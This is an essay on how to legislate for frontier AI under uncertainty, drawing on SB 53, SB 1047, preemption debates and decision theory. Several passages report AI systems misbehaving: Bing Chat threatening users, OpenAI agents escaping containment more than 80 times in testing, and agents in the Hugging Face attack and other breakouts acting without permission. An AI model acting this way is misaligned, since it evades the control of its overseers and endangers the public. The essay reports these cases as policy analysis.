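The industry's figures overstate the problem that state laws pose for frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but hardly any deal with frontier models. California and New York share a definition of a frontier developer, so a company can do much of its preparation for both states' laws at once.

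Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, argued on the same panel that states can try out different rules and give Congress examples to build on. His own frontier AI bill passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June, he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state laws in the House discussion draft. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the panel. Yet he would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the main subject of the frontier AI laws.

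Tobacco regulation shows how a weak federal law can block stronger state laws. South Dakota considered requiring a skull and crossbones on cigarette packs, but tobacco companies fought such proposals, and the federal law, which required only a one-line warning, kept the states from going further. The companies had confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research, but they paid for a campaign to make the science look unsettled. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". Bommasani and colleagues think stronger warnings would have changed smoking habits more.

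Nobody can know how many people a skull and crossbones would have persuaded to stop smoking. Even with the federal rule in place, the states could still sue the tobacco companies, and they later did so and won the 1998 settlement. That history matters for the wording of a federal AI law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state law, which should leave room for some lawsuits even where states could no longer write their own safety rules.

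Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. The revised FRONTIER Act comes closer to this by setting a minimum that states could exceed. That minimum would prevent a repeat of the tobacco case, but companies would still face different rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide which law protects people more. One law might require reports within 24 hours but only of deaths, while another might allow 72 hours but cover every loss of control.

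Companies' accounts could show how much differing laws cost them, but people also disagree about who should make the laws. Some think Californians are entitled to more protection than Congress will give them, and they may accept a good deal of duplicated paperwork to get it. Others think California should not set policy for the whole country and will object even if the paperwork costs little.

### What should count as evidence

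Several of these disputes rest on a disagreement about how much a legislature should know before it acts. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, argued that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting rules that commit them heavily to one course. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton go further in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They regard estimates of the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence as meaningless because no past data exist to check them against.

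Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of proof can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and researchers wanted to know why. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report, because it had no duty to publish one and little to gain from doing so. If legislators refuse to require such reports until someone proves they are necessary, companies may never release the evidence that would prove it.

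They also think the evidence that does appear is biased. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtle prejudice and effects on society are harder to measure. Companies fund or employ many of the people who study AI. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Even if each flight had carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would have happened about 39 percent of the time.

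Casper and colleagues are openly suspicious of some calls for more evidence. They compare the congressional letter opposing SB 1047 with a doctor's 1965 testimony against acting on tobacco, and the wording is hard to tell apart. They also point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to companies, including start-ups they had co-founded, and that the article did not disclose these ties. A note was later added to the article stating that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

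A conflict of interest is a good reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong, and honest scientists also ask for more evidence. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because by 1965 researchers had shown that smoking caused cancer and the industry was denying their findings, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. The tobacco case therefore supports making companies disclose what they know more than it supports acting before the harm is established.

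Climate change is a closer match because scientists predicted the harm before it was obvious. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's own projections of warming proved 63 to 83 percent accurate, according to Bommasani and colleagues. In the California report, they use this case to argue that legislators should consider forecasts, simulations and theory as well as harm that has already happened. They add that people can know a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode.

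But the people who forecast global warming and nuclear explosions had well-tested physics to work from. AI researchers have no theory that tells them when a model will become dangerous. Climate change is also a warning that came true, and a fair test would include warnings about other technologies that did not come true. Forecasts about AI deserve some weight, though less than a climate model does. A forecast is more useful if people can check it within a year or two, as they can with a predicted score on a particular test.

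The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and Li both helped write the California report, which recommends transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection even though the evidence of catastrophic risk is incomplete. Casper and colleagues support similar measures and list 15 goals for rules that would help governments learn about AI. The 2024 article's high standard applied only to policies that are hard to reverse, and a duty to publish a report is fairly easy to repeal.

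The main disagreement is about rules that stop a company from doing something, such as a licence requirement or an order to halt training. The International AI Safety Report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, calls the choice an "evidence dilemma" because early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. Better research can make both mistakes less likely. Until then, legislators have to decide which mistake they would rather risk, and their answer will depend on their values.

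## Why it is hard to tell which choices are right

By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, long enough for people to start arguing about whether it works. They cannot settle the argument by looking at what AI companies have done since January, because nobody can see what those companies would have done without the law. Other laws, accidents and promises also affected the companies during the same months. Research fields can take years to respond to a law, and people disagree about what a good response would be.

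### What companies would have done anyway

Furman and colleagues could estimate the effect of the stem cell policy because RNA interference was a similar field that the policy did not cover. Frontier AI has no similar field outside the rules to compare it with. A few companies do most of the research, and both the Californian and European rules apply to them.

One way to estimate the effect of SB 53 is to compare large developers with smaller ones, which have lighter duties under the law. Suppose the large developers increase their safety staff from 400 to 600 in a year, while the smaller ones go from 50 to 60. If both groups would otherwise have grown by 20 percent, the heavier duties account for 120 of the large developers' 200 new hires. But the large developers also had the worst accidents. If they hired 90 of those 120 people because of the Hugging Face attack, the law accounts for only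 30, a quarter of the estimate.

The effects of the measures taken around late September 2026 will be especially hard to separate. Within about a week, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, six technology companies signed the White House accord, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Governor Newsom had also just signed an executive order and two AI bills. If OpenAI contains its agents better in 2027, supporters of each measure could claim credit.

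New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, a year after California's SB 53. Different start dates sometimes help researchers separate the effects of two laws, but large developers already follow similar rules under SB 53. If they change little when RAISE takes effect, that will not show what RAISE would have done alone.

Counts of accidents are hard to interpret too. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty failures would be a rate of 10 percent in 800 tests but 0.001 percent in 8 million. There is also no earlier count to compare it with, and a company that monitors its agents more closely will find more failures even if the agents behave no worse.

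### When to judge a law, and by what standard

A researcher judging the stem cell policy in 2003 would have found severe damage, while one judging it in 2007 would have found no clear effect. Peltzman criticized the 1962 drug amendments after eleven years, and Carpenter described their influence on medical science after almost fifty. A student who starts a five-year doctorate on AI auditing in 2026, because Illinois will require audits, will finish in 2031. By then, developers will have replaced the models the student set out to study.

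The choice of standard matters as much as the date. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that all policy analysis involves value judgments, because the analyst has to choose what to measure and how to weigh it. The paper's tool scores how strongly a proposal emphasizes each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Users decide how much each goal matters, and the tool does not estimate whether the proposal would work.

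People who agree on a law's effects can reach opposite verdicts because they weigh its goals differently, and better data would not resolve that disagreement. Suppose they all rate a law at +4 for safety, −3 for competition and −2 for economic growth. Someone who gives safety 60 percent of the weight, and each of the other goals 20 percent, gets a total of +1.4. Someone who gives safety 20 percent and the others 40 percent each gets −1.2.

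People have already judged SB 53 by different standards. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) reports that Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough". Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, took opposition from OpenAI and other companies as a sign that it was "actually doing something". But companies would also oppose a harmful law, so their opposition doesn't show whether this one is good.

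*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law more precisely, as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that can guide later laws. On that view, legislators should judge SB 53 by what they have learned from it, even if it has not yet made any model safer. But few of the experts who could judge this are outsiders. Of the people who wrote or advised on the report, one has since joined the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, another has joined Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

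### Forecasts about a law that never took effect

Opponents of SB 1047 confidently predicted in 2024 that it would cause economic harm. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* warned that technology companies would leave the state, taking their tax revenue with them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment, expose start-ups to new liability and push developers towards other states and countries. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can check these predictions or supporters' predictions that it would have prevented disasters.

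The bill also changed while people were making forecasts about it. Andreessen Horowitz wrote on August 2 that a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have too much freedom to redefine which models the law covered. The legislature removed the division within three weeks.

Some of the claims did not depend on the bill passing. In August 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that SB 1047 was premature and would duplicate federal efforts. Five months later, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, the most important of those efforts. The Chamber had described the federal efforts of the time reasonably well, but it assumed they would last.

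Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that the number of covered models would probably at least triple within a year, and called it "a virtual certainty" that SB 1047 would soon cover many start-ups. It cited three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But SB 1047 applied that figure only to computation used to fine-tune a covered model, and Andreessen Horowitz compared it with entire training runs. The main threshold was 10²⁶ operations. In May 2026, Epoch counted three models above that threshold, all from OpenAI or xAI. That count is probably too low, but the prediction about start-ups looks wrong so far.

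### What SB 53's first year can test

SB 53 can test only the milder predictions, because it has no shutdown duty and few of SB 1047's other contested provisions. One such prediction is that any frontier AI law would drive investment out of California. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026. The article says this was about 90 percent of the national total, but also three times as much as all other states combined, which would be 75 percent. Either share is hard to reconcile with investment leaving the state.

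However, about half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the total is weak evidence about start-ups. Investment might also have been higher without the law. And a company gains little by moving to avoid SB 53, because whether the law applies does not depend on where the company trains its models.

A prediction about enforcement has held up better. In November 2025, the advocacy group ARI argued that SB 53 provided no systematic way to check whether companies kept their commitments, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first prominent accusation, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, came from a watchdog group. Enforcement was easier to predict than investment because ARI could see the gap in the statute's text and did not have to guess how companies would behave.

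The law's incident reports missed one of the most important events of the year, the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. California learned from the companies' own disclosures that its definition of a reportable incident was too narrow.

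Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, and predicted that rules on outside audits could return under California's next governor. Part of that prediction came true early, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two auditing bills from 2025, in September, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Hugging Face attack, which Wiener could not have foreseen, probably helped the bills become law.

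### Promises and progress

People who preferred voluntary commitments to legislation were also predicting, at least implicitly, that companies would keep their promises when doing so became expensive. By July 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic (2024) noted in a letter about SB 1047. In its own framework, Anthropic went further and pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

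Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). This is a strong reason not to rely on promises that companies can rewrite, especially since Anthropic had done more than most to promote them. But OpenAI still paused some of its training that summer, even though no frontier AI law required it to.

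It is also unclear why Anthropic made the change. SB 53 had taken effect eight weeks earlier, and its penalties for breaking a published framework give companies a reason to promise less. Competition is the simpler explanation, since the new wording mentions competitors directly, but both may have contributed.

Predictions about the technology itself have more consistently been too low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, gave it 2.3 percent. AI systems reached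 that standard in July 2025.

One unlikely event can happen without anyone having made a mistake, but repeated underestimates of AI progress are a reason to expect faster progress. Progress faster than experts expect does not clearly favour either side of the debate over when to legislate, because dangerous abilities will arrive sooner but a law's definitions will also stop working sooner. Better AI test scores also do not show that experts have underestimated the harm AI will do. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how worried they were about human extinction, so legislators cannot use that accuracy to decide whose long-term warnings to believe.

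### A law that the personal computer overtook

Congress has guessed wrong about a technology's direction before. In the late 1980s, Japanese companies developed digital audio tape recorders, which could copy music without losing quality. Record companies feared that people would make endless copies, and their threats to sue helped keep the recorders out of American shops. In 1992, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, a compromise between the record companies and the manufacturers.

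The Act required digital recorders to include a system that let people copy an original recording but not make further copies from that copy. Manufacturers and importers paid a royalty of 2 percent on recorders, normally up to $8 each, and 3 percent on blank media. In return, record companies could not sue people for copying music at home for noncommercial use.

Congress defined a digital audio recording device as one designed or marketed mainly to make audio copies for private use. A personal computer has many other uses, so the definition did not cover it. By the end of the decade, people were using computers to copy music from discs and share it over the internet, while digital tape had never become popular in American homes.

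In 1998, record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable music player, for not complying with the Audio Home Recording Act. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1999 because the Rio copied music from a computer's hard drive, and a hard drive full of programs and other data was not a "digital musical recording" under the Act. The law remained in force, but it didn't cover most copying. Compute thresholds could fail similarly as developers find other ways to improve their models.

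It is not clear that Congress should have written a broader definition. That might have forced computer makers to build copying controls into machines that people used mostly for other purposes, which could have been much worse than an irrelevant law about tape recorders. It is also unclear how much the Act harmed digital tape, which was expensive and reached American shops late. Even after three decades, people can say that Congress misjudged where copying would happen, but they can't say which law would have been best.

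### Anthropic's letters on SB 1047

Anthropic's two letters about SB 1047 show one way to judge a law without being sure of its effects. The company had an interest in the outcome, since the bill would have regulated it. But it listed its objections in detail, proposed specific changes, and revised its opinion when the legislature adopted some of those changes.

In July 2024, Anthropic told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a developer for having inadequate precautions even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic said this might suit an industry with established best practices, but AI developers were still working out theirs. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety framework, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to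 a product. Anthropic warned that an overly prescriptive law risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

Anthropic proposed that the state require developers to publish a safety plan and tell the truth about it, but let them choose what it contained. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share legal responsibility. Anthropic called this deterrence, because developers would have a reason to look for precautions that worked, and regulators would not have to know in advance what those were. But deterrence, like any threat of a lawsuit, is weakest against the largest disasters.

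On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill, describing it as roughly halfway between the original and the version his company had proposed. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the August text and with SB 53, which became law a year later.

| Issue | Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 in August 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
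| New regulator | Remove the Frontier Model Division | Removed, with some powers moved to another agency | No new regulator |
| Enforcement before harm | Limit it mainly to missing plans, broken plans and false statements | Much narrower, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders | Penalties for breaking a published framework or the disclosure rules |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Take the quality of the plan into account | Adopted | No equivalent rule |
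| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Remove | Kept | None |

Anthropic (2024) concluded in the August letter that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Its remaining concerns included unclear rules for auditors and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. It thought these burdens would be manageable if officials used their powers carefully. Its judgment therefore depended partly on how future officials would behave, which nobody could have learned from the bill's text.

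In its July letter, Anthropic had promised support only if the legislature made all of the proposed changes. In August, it weighed the version that Newsom could sign rather than rejecting the bill over the missing changes. Legislators face the same kind of choice, because the ideal law is rarely among their options.

Some of Anthropic's predictions have held up so far. It doubted that Congress would act in time, and by December 2026 Congress had passed no frontier AI law. It also expected that AI could enable serious misuse in as little as one to three years, a period that runs until August 2027. The 2026 break-ins fall within that period, but they only weakly support the prediction because they involved agents acting without permission rather than criminals misusing a model.

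The August letter also warned that transparency alone might let companies adopt very weak safety plans with no penalty beyond public disapproval. Anthropic's later retreat from its pause pledge shows why that warning mattered. SB 53 kept SB 1047's transparency rules but not its liability rule, so a developer with a weak plan has less to lose than Anthropic had recommended.

### When the long run could go either way

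Philosophers call a more general version of this problem cluelessness. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, James Lenman (2000) considered the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences overall. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany sparing a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Small acts can change who meets whom and which children are born, and those effects multiply over the centuries. Lenman argued that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so they give us little idea whether an act will turn out for the best.

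Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, replied that many such cases are harmless. If you help someone cross a road, you might change the timing of a birth and so cause a future tyrant to exist, or prevent one, and you have no reason to think either more likely. Suppose the foreseeable benefit is worth 10 units, and the hidden effects are equally likely to add or subtract 1,000. The expected total is still 10, so you can judge the act by its foreseeable benefit. Lenman had doubted that people may treat ignorance as equal odds, but Greaves thinks it is reasonable when the possibilities are symmetrical.

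She calls this simple cluelessness, and contrasts it with complex cluelessness, where people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no good way to weigh them. For example, a charity that saves lives may also change the size of a population, and people can argue over whether that helps or harms later generations. The reasons on each side are not symmetrical, so they do not simply cancel out.

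Frontier AI laws raise both problems. A new law will change whom companies hire and which researchers happen to meet, and nobody has a reason to expect these chance effects to do more harm than good. But mandatory tests can reveal dangers and also help developers build more powerful systems. Rules that discourage open weights can prevent misuse and also hold back academic safety research.

In a complex case, the foreseeable benefit may not be enough to decide. Suppose it is again worth 10, but the expected long-run effect ranges from −50 to +60, depending on which of several reasonable assumptions a legislator makes. The total is then between −40 and +70. Improving the law by 5 units shifts the range to −35 to +75, which still includes large losses and large gains. If the two options had started out exactly equal, any improvement would have settled the choice.

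Some choices can still be judged. Some long-run effects fade, though Freitas-Groff's research on referendums suggests we can't assume they will. His figures suggest that a narrow vote still made a difference a century later in about two cases out of five, and little or none in the others. Choices also differ in how many ways they could affect the distant future. A ban on lying about safety tests could misdirect research in fewer obvious ways than a rule that specifies which tests to run, so its foreseeable benefit is a better guide to whether it is right.

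Lenman thought that people can still make moral choices because they have reasons to act that do not depend on adding up all the consequences, such as duties to the people in front of them. A legislator can similarly think that companies owe the public the truth about serious dangers, whatever effect telling it has on AI research in 2060.

### Whether uncertainty is a reason to wait

Not knowing whether a law will help is not enough reason to reject it, because we also don't know whether having no law would be better. Some people oppose laws on this ground, but they need a further reason to treat inaction as the safe choice.

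There are several possible reasons to delay or reject a law, but none applies to every law. A legislature that waits can still act later, whereas a statute may be hard to repeal. This supports waiting when mistakes in the law would last longer than the harm it is meant to prevent. The case for waiting is weaker when the harm is permanent, as it could be if a company released the weights of a dangerous model. Some of a law's burdens are also predictable, while its benefits may be speculative. This is a good reason to reject a burdensome law with an implausible benefit, but a weak reason to reject a duty to publish a report. Someone may also believe that governments should not restrict people without strong justification. That is a serious principle, but it comes from a view about freedom, not from uncertainty about AI.

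The opposite argument, "We don't know how dangerous AI is, so we must regulate it," has the same flaw. It treats legislation as the safe choice, although a bad law could entrench poor tests, drive out useful researchers or give officials powers they later misuse. A small chance of catastrophe can justify a law only if the law is likely to reduce that chance enough to outweigh the harm it does.

A person can also be unsure about one bill without being unsure whether to legislate at all. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but in his veto message, which the California Assembly committee quotes in its analysis of SB 53, he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He signed a narrower law a year later.

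AI companies also remain subject to existing law while legislators wait. Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2024 that existing law already prohibited the harms SB 1047 addressed, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI will test part of that claim. The state is bringing two claims, one under its Unfair Competition Law and one under the law of public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count violations quite differently. SB 53, by comparison, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a single violation.

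OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. If the case goes to trial, a judge may have to decide how carefully a company must contain its agents during tests. The judge would know no more than legislators do about which precautions work, and would be applying laws written without AI agents in mind.

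## How to choose when the probabilities are unknown

Legislators have to vote on frontier AI bills even when nobody can reliably estimate what the bills will do. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), calls this deep uncertainty, which it defines as a situation where analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible outcomes are, or how to value them.

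Frontier AI laws fit every part of this definition because people disagree about how safety and capability research affect each other, when serious harm might come, and how to weigh a law's effects. No method can remove these disagreements, but legislators can work out which of them matter to a particular vote.

### Three policies and three possible futures

In an invented example, a legislature can require developers to get a licence before they train or release a frontier model, pass a disclosure law and pay for government experts who test models and act on what companies report, or pass nothing. The risk may be severe and come soon, be moderate and come later, or turn out to be small.

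The table gives the total loss in each case, including the harm from AI and the burden of the law. The numbers in brackets are regrets, explained below.

| Policy | Severe risk comes soon | Moderate risk comes later | Risk is small | Expected loss at equal odds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing | 20 (0) | 30 (15) | 40 (40) | 30 | 40 |
| Disclosure law plus state capacity | 50 (30) | 15 (0) | 10 (10) | 25 | 30 |
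| No law | 100 (80) | 40 (25) | 0 (0) | 46.7 | 80 |

The usual way to choose is to pick the policy with the lowest expected loss, which is calculated by multiplying the policy's loss in each future by the probability of that future and adding the results. If the three futures are equally likely, the disclosure law has the lowest expected loss, at 25.

But people who know nothing about the probabilities have no good reason to call them equal, and the answer can depend on how they divide the futures. Suppose an analyst splits severe risk into biological attacks and cyberattacks, with the same losses for each, and treats all four futures as equally likely. Severe risk now gets half the weight instead of a third, and licensing has the lower expected loss, at 27.5 against 31.25 for the disclosure law.

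A legislator who distrusts all such probabilities could choose the policy whose worst possible loss is smallest, a rule economists call maximin. This rule would again favor licensing, which would lose at most 40, while the disclosure law could lose 50. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two rules lead to the same choice only in special cases.

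Regret compares a policy with the best that the legislature could have done in the same future:

Regret = the policy's loss − the smallest loss that any listed policy would have produced in that future

If severe risk comes soon, the disclosure law loses 50 and the best policy loses 20, so the disclosure law's regret is 50 − 20 = 30. Minimax regret, a rule that the statistician L. J. Savage described around 1950, means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In this example, that is the disclosure law, whose largest regret is 30.

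The result depends heavily on a few entries. If the loss under the disclosure law were 65 rather than 50 when severe risk comes soon, that law's largest regret would be 45, and licensing would be the better choice with 40. The two policies tie when that loss is 60. Licensing would also be the better choice if its own loss when the risk is small were below 30 instead of 40. Some other entries can change greatly without affecting the choice. Two legislators might disagree about whether the loss from severe risk without any law would be 70 or 700, yet both should choose the disclosure law, because having no law is the best choice only if that loss is below 50.

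The method therefore shows legislators which disputed numbers their choice depends on, but it cannot supply those numbers. Here they would need to know how much harm an unnecessary licensing law would do, and how well a disclosure law would protect people from a severe risk that came soon. In SB 53's first year, companies did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, which gives some reason to expect a larger loss under a disclosure law. A better definition of a reportable incident would be a reason to expect a smaller loss.

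### Testing a policy against many futures

Real choices involve far more than nine numbers. Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making, a method in which a computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one guess about how the world works with one policy. Analysts look for a robust policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of scenarios and by the standards of people with different values.

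Much of the work is searching for scenarios in which a favoured policy does badly, and revising the policy if those scenarios are plausible. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as making better decisions rather than better predictions. It is therefore safer to include a few impossible scenarios than to leave out one that might come true. When Lempert and colleagues tried the method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century, they found no fixed strategy that was robust.

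They also suggest asking how much the probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion, which doesn't require people to agree on them. In the example, suppose we vary the probability of one future and keep the other two equally likely. Licensing has a lower expected loss than the disclosure law only if the chance of severe risk soon is above about 43 percent. Having no law is best only if the chance that the risk is small is above about 79 percent. A legislator who puts the chance of severe risk soon at 5 percent and one who puts it at 35 percent could therefore vote for the same bill, if both divide the remainder equally.

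Legislators still have to decide what counts as doing reasonably well. If they accept a regret of up to 30, only the disclosure law is robust. If they accept up to 40, licensing is robust too, and they need another reason to choose between the two.

Climate researchers have used a similar approach with many more scenarios. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates each policy's regret, which is how much worse it would do than the best policy for a given model of the world. It selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models, and finds that allowing for errors in the models favours faster cuts in CO2 emissions. An analyst of frontier AI laws has no comparable theory and would have to guess many of the relationships, so running a million scenarios could give a false impression of precision.

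### When waiting is worth it

A legislature can also put off the choice and learn more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the value of doing so in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government is deciding whether to build on a wilderness area. If it waits, it can still build after learning that people care little about the wilderness, but if it builds first and then learns that they care a great deal, it can't restore what it destroyed. Leaving the land alone therefore has an extra value as long as the government expects to learn something. This is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

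The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a more general theory in a 1994 book on investment. As *Metis AI* (2026) summarizes it, someone who can choose when to make an irreversible commitment holds something like a financial option, and gives it up by committing. A small expected gain therefore does not justify committing, because it must also cover the value of the lost option.

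If the commitment is a statute that will be hard to repeal, this reasoning favours waiting. Suppose an unnecessary licensing law does 4 units of harm a year. The total harm is 4 if legislators can repeal it after a year, but 40 if they are stuck with it for ten years. The second case is a serious possibility, because there is evidence that narrowly passed policies often survive for decades.

But harm from AI can also be permanent, for example if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model. A legislature that waits for better evidence may then lose its chance to prevent the harm, so the same reasoning favours acting.

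Which kind of irreversibility matters more depends on how quickly people learn and how quickly the danger grows. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be the best climate policy if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. It cites work by Pindyck and by Cai and Lontzek as finding that lasting harm usually matters more under realistic assumptions, which supports taxing carbon soon. AI systems change much faster than the climate, which strengthens the case for acting early, but researchers may also learn about AI faster.

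In the invented example, waiting is worth at most about 13.3, before subtracting any losses from delay. If the legislature knew which future was coming, it would choose the best policy for that future and lose 20, 15 or 0, an average of about 11.7 at equal odds. Passing the disclosure law now has an expected loss of 25, so perfect information would reduce the expected loss by about 13.3. Real evidence is never perfect, so waiting for it cannot be worth more than that. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that Arrow and Fisher's option value cannot exceed the value of information when the choice is between full development and none.

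The cost of delay could easily be larger. If waiting adds 40 to the loss when severe risk comes soon, and nothing in the other two futures, its expected cost is also about 13.3, which cancels the whole benefit. If the legislature learned only whether severe risk is coming soon, the benefit would fall to 10.

Waiting also has value only if the legislature can act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cites a warning that a delayed decision counts as an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later and faces a limited loss in the meantime. Congress may not meet either condition. Suppose waiting provides perfect information, and its only drawback is that the votes for a law may be gone by then, whichever future is coming. In the example, the legislature should wait only if it has at least a 62 percent chance of still being able to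 choose freely.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company can run a pilot instead of waiting or fully adopting AI. A pilot has a limited cost and teaches the company things about its own operations that it wouldn't learn by waiting. A disclosure law could do the same for a government, especially if companies would otherwise keep the evidence to themselves. But the government benefits fully only if it can change the law in response to what it learns.

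*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) applies a similar distinction to regulation. People learn about a technology partly by using it more widely and partly as time passes. Wider use risks making a dangerous technology impossible to withdraw, while waiting delays its benefits. A government might therefore let companies expand gradually and adjust the pace as evidence arrives. But it would need to measure the danger before the expansion became irreversible, and AI evaluators cannot yet do that reliably.

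### What a regulator can commit to before the science is known

Much of the writing on AI policy under deep uncertainty offers principles rather than calculations. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that governments build the capacity to act early and expand their response, keep their rules responsive to new conditions, and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. These recommendations are not enough for a legislator to decide whether to vote for a licensing bill.

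In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies minimax regret to a regulator's decision about how one company must divide its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If extra computing power for safety comes from customers, they get less service but new models arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, new models arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but also means the world spends longer at each dangerous level of capability.

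Gan's formula for the danger in any month is:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

λ is the monthly rate at which people might permanently lose control of AI. F is the level of capability, and Ḟ is how fast it rises. The term h is the danger from spending a month at a given level, and k is the danger from each step up. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves all later danger. The regulator tries to minimize total danger without reducing service to customers too much or delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months.

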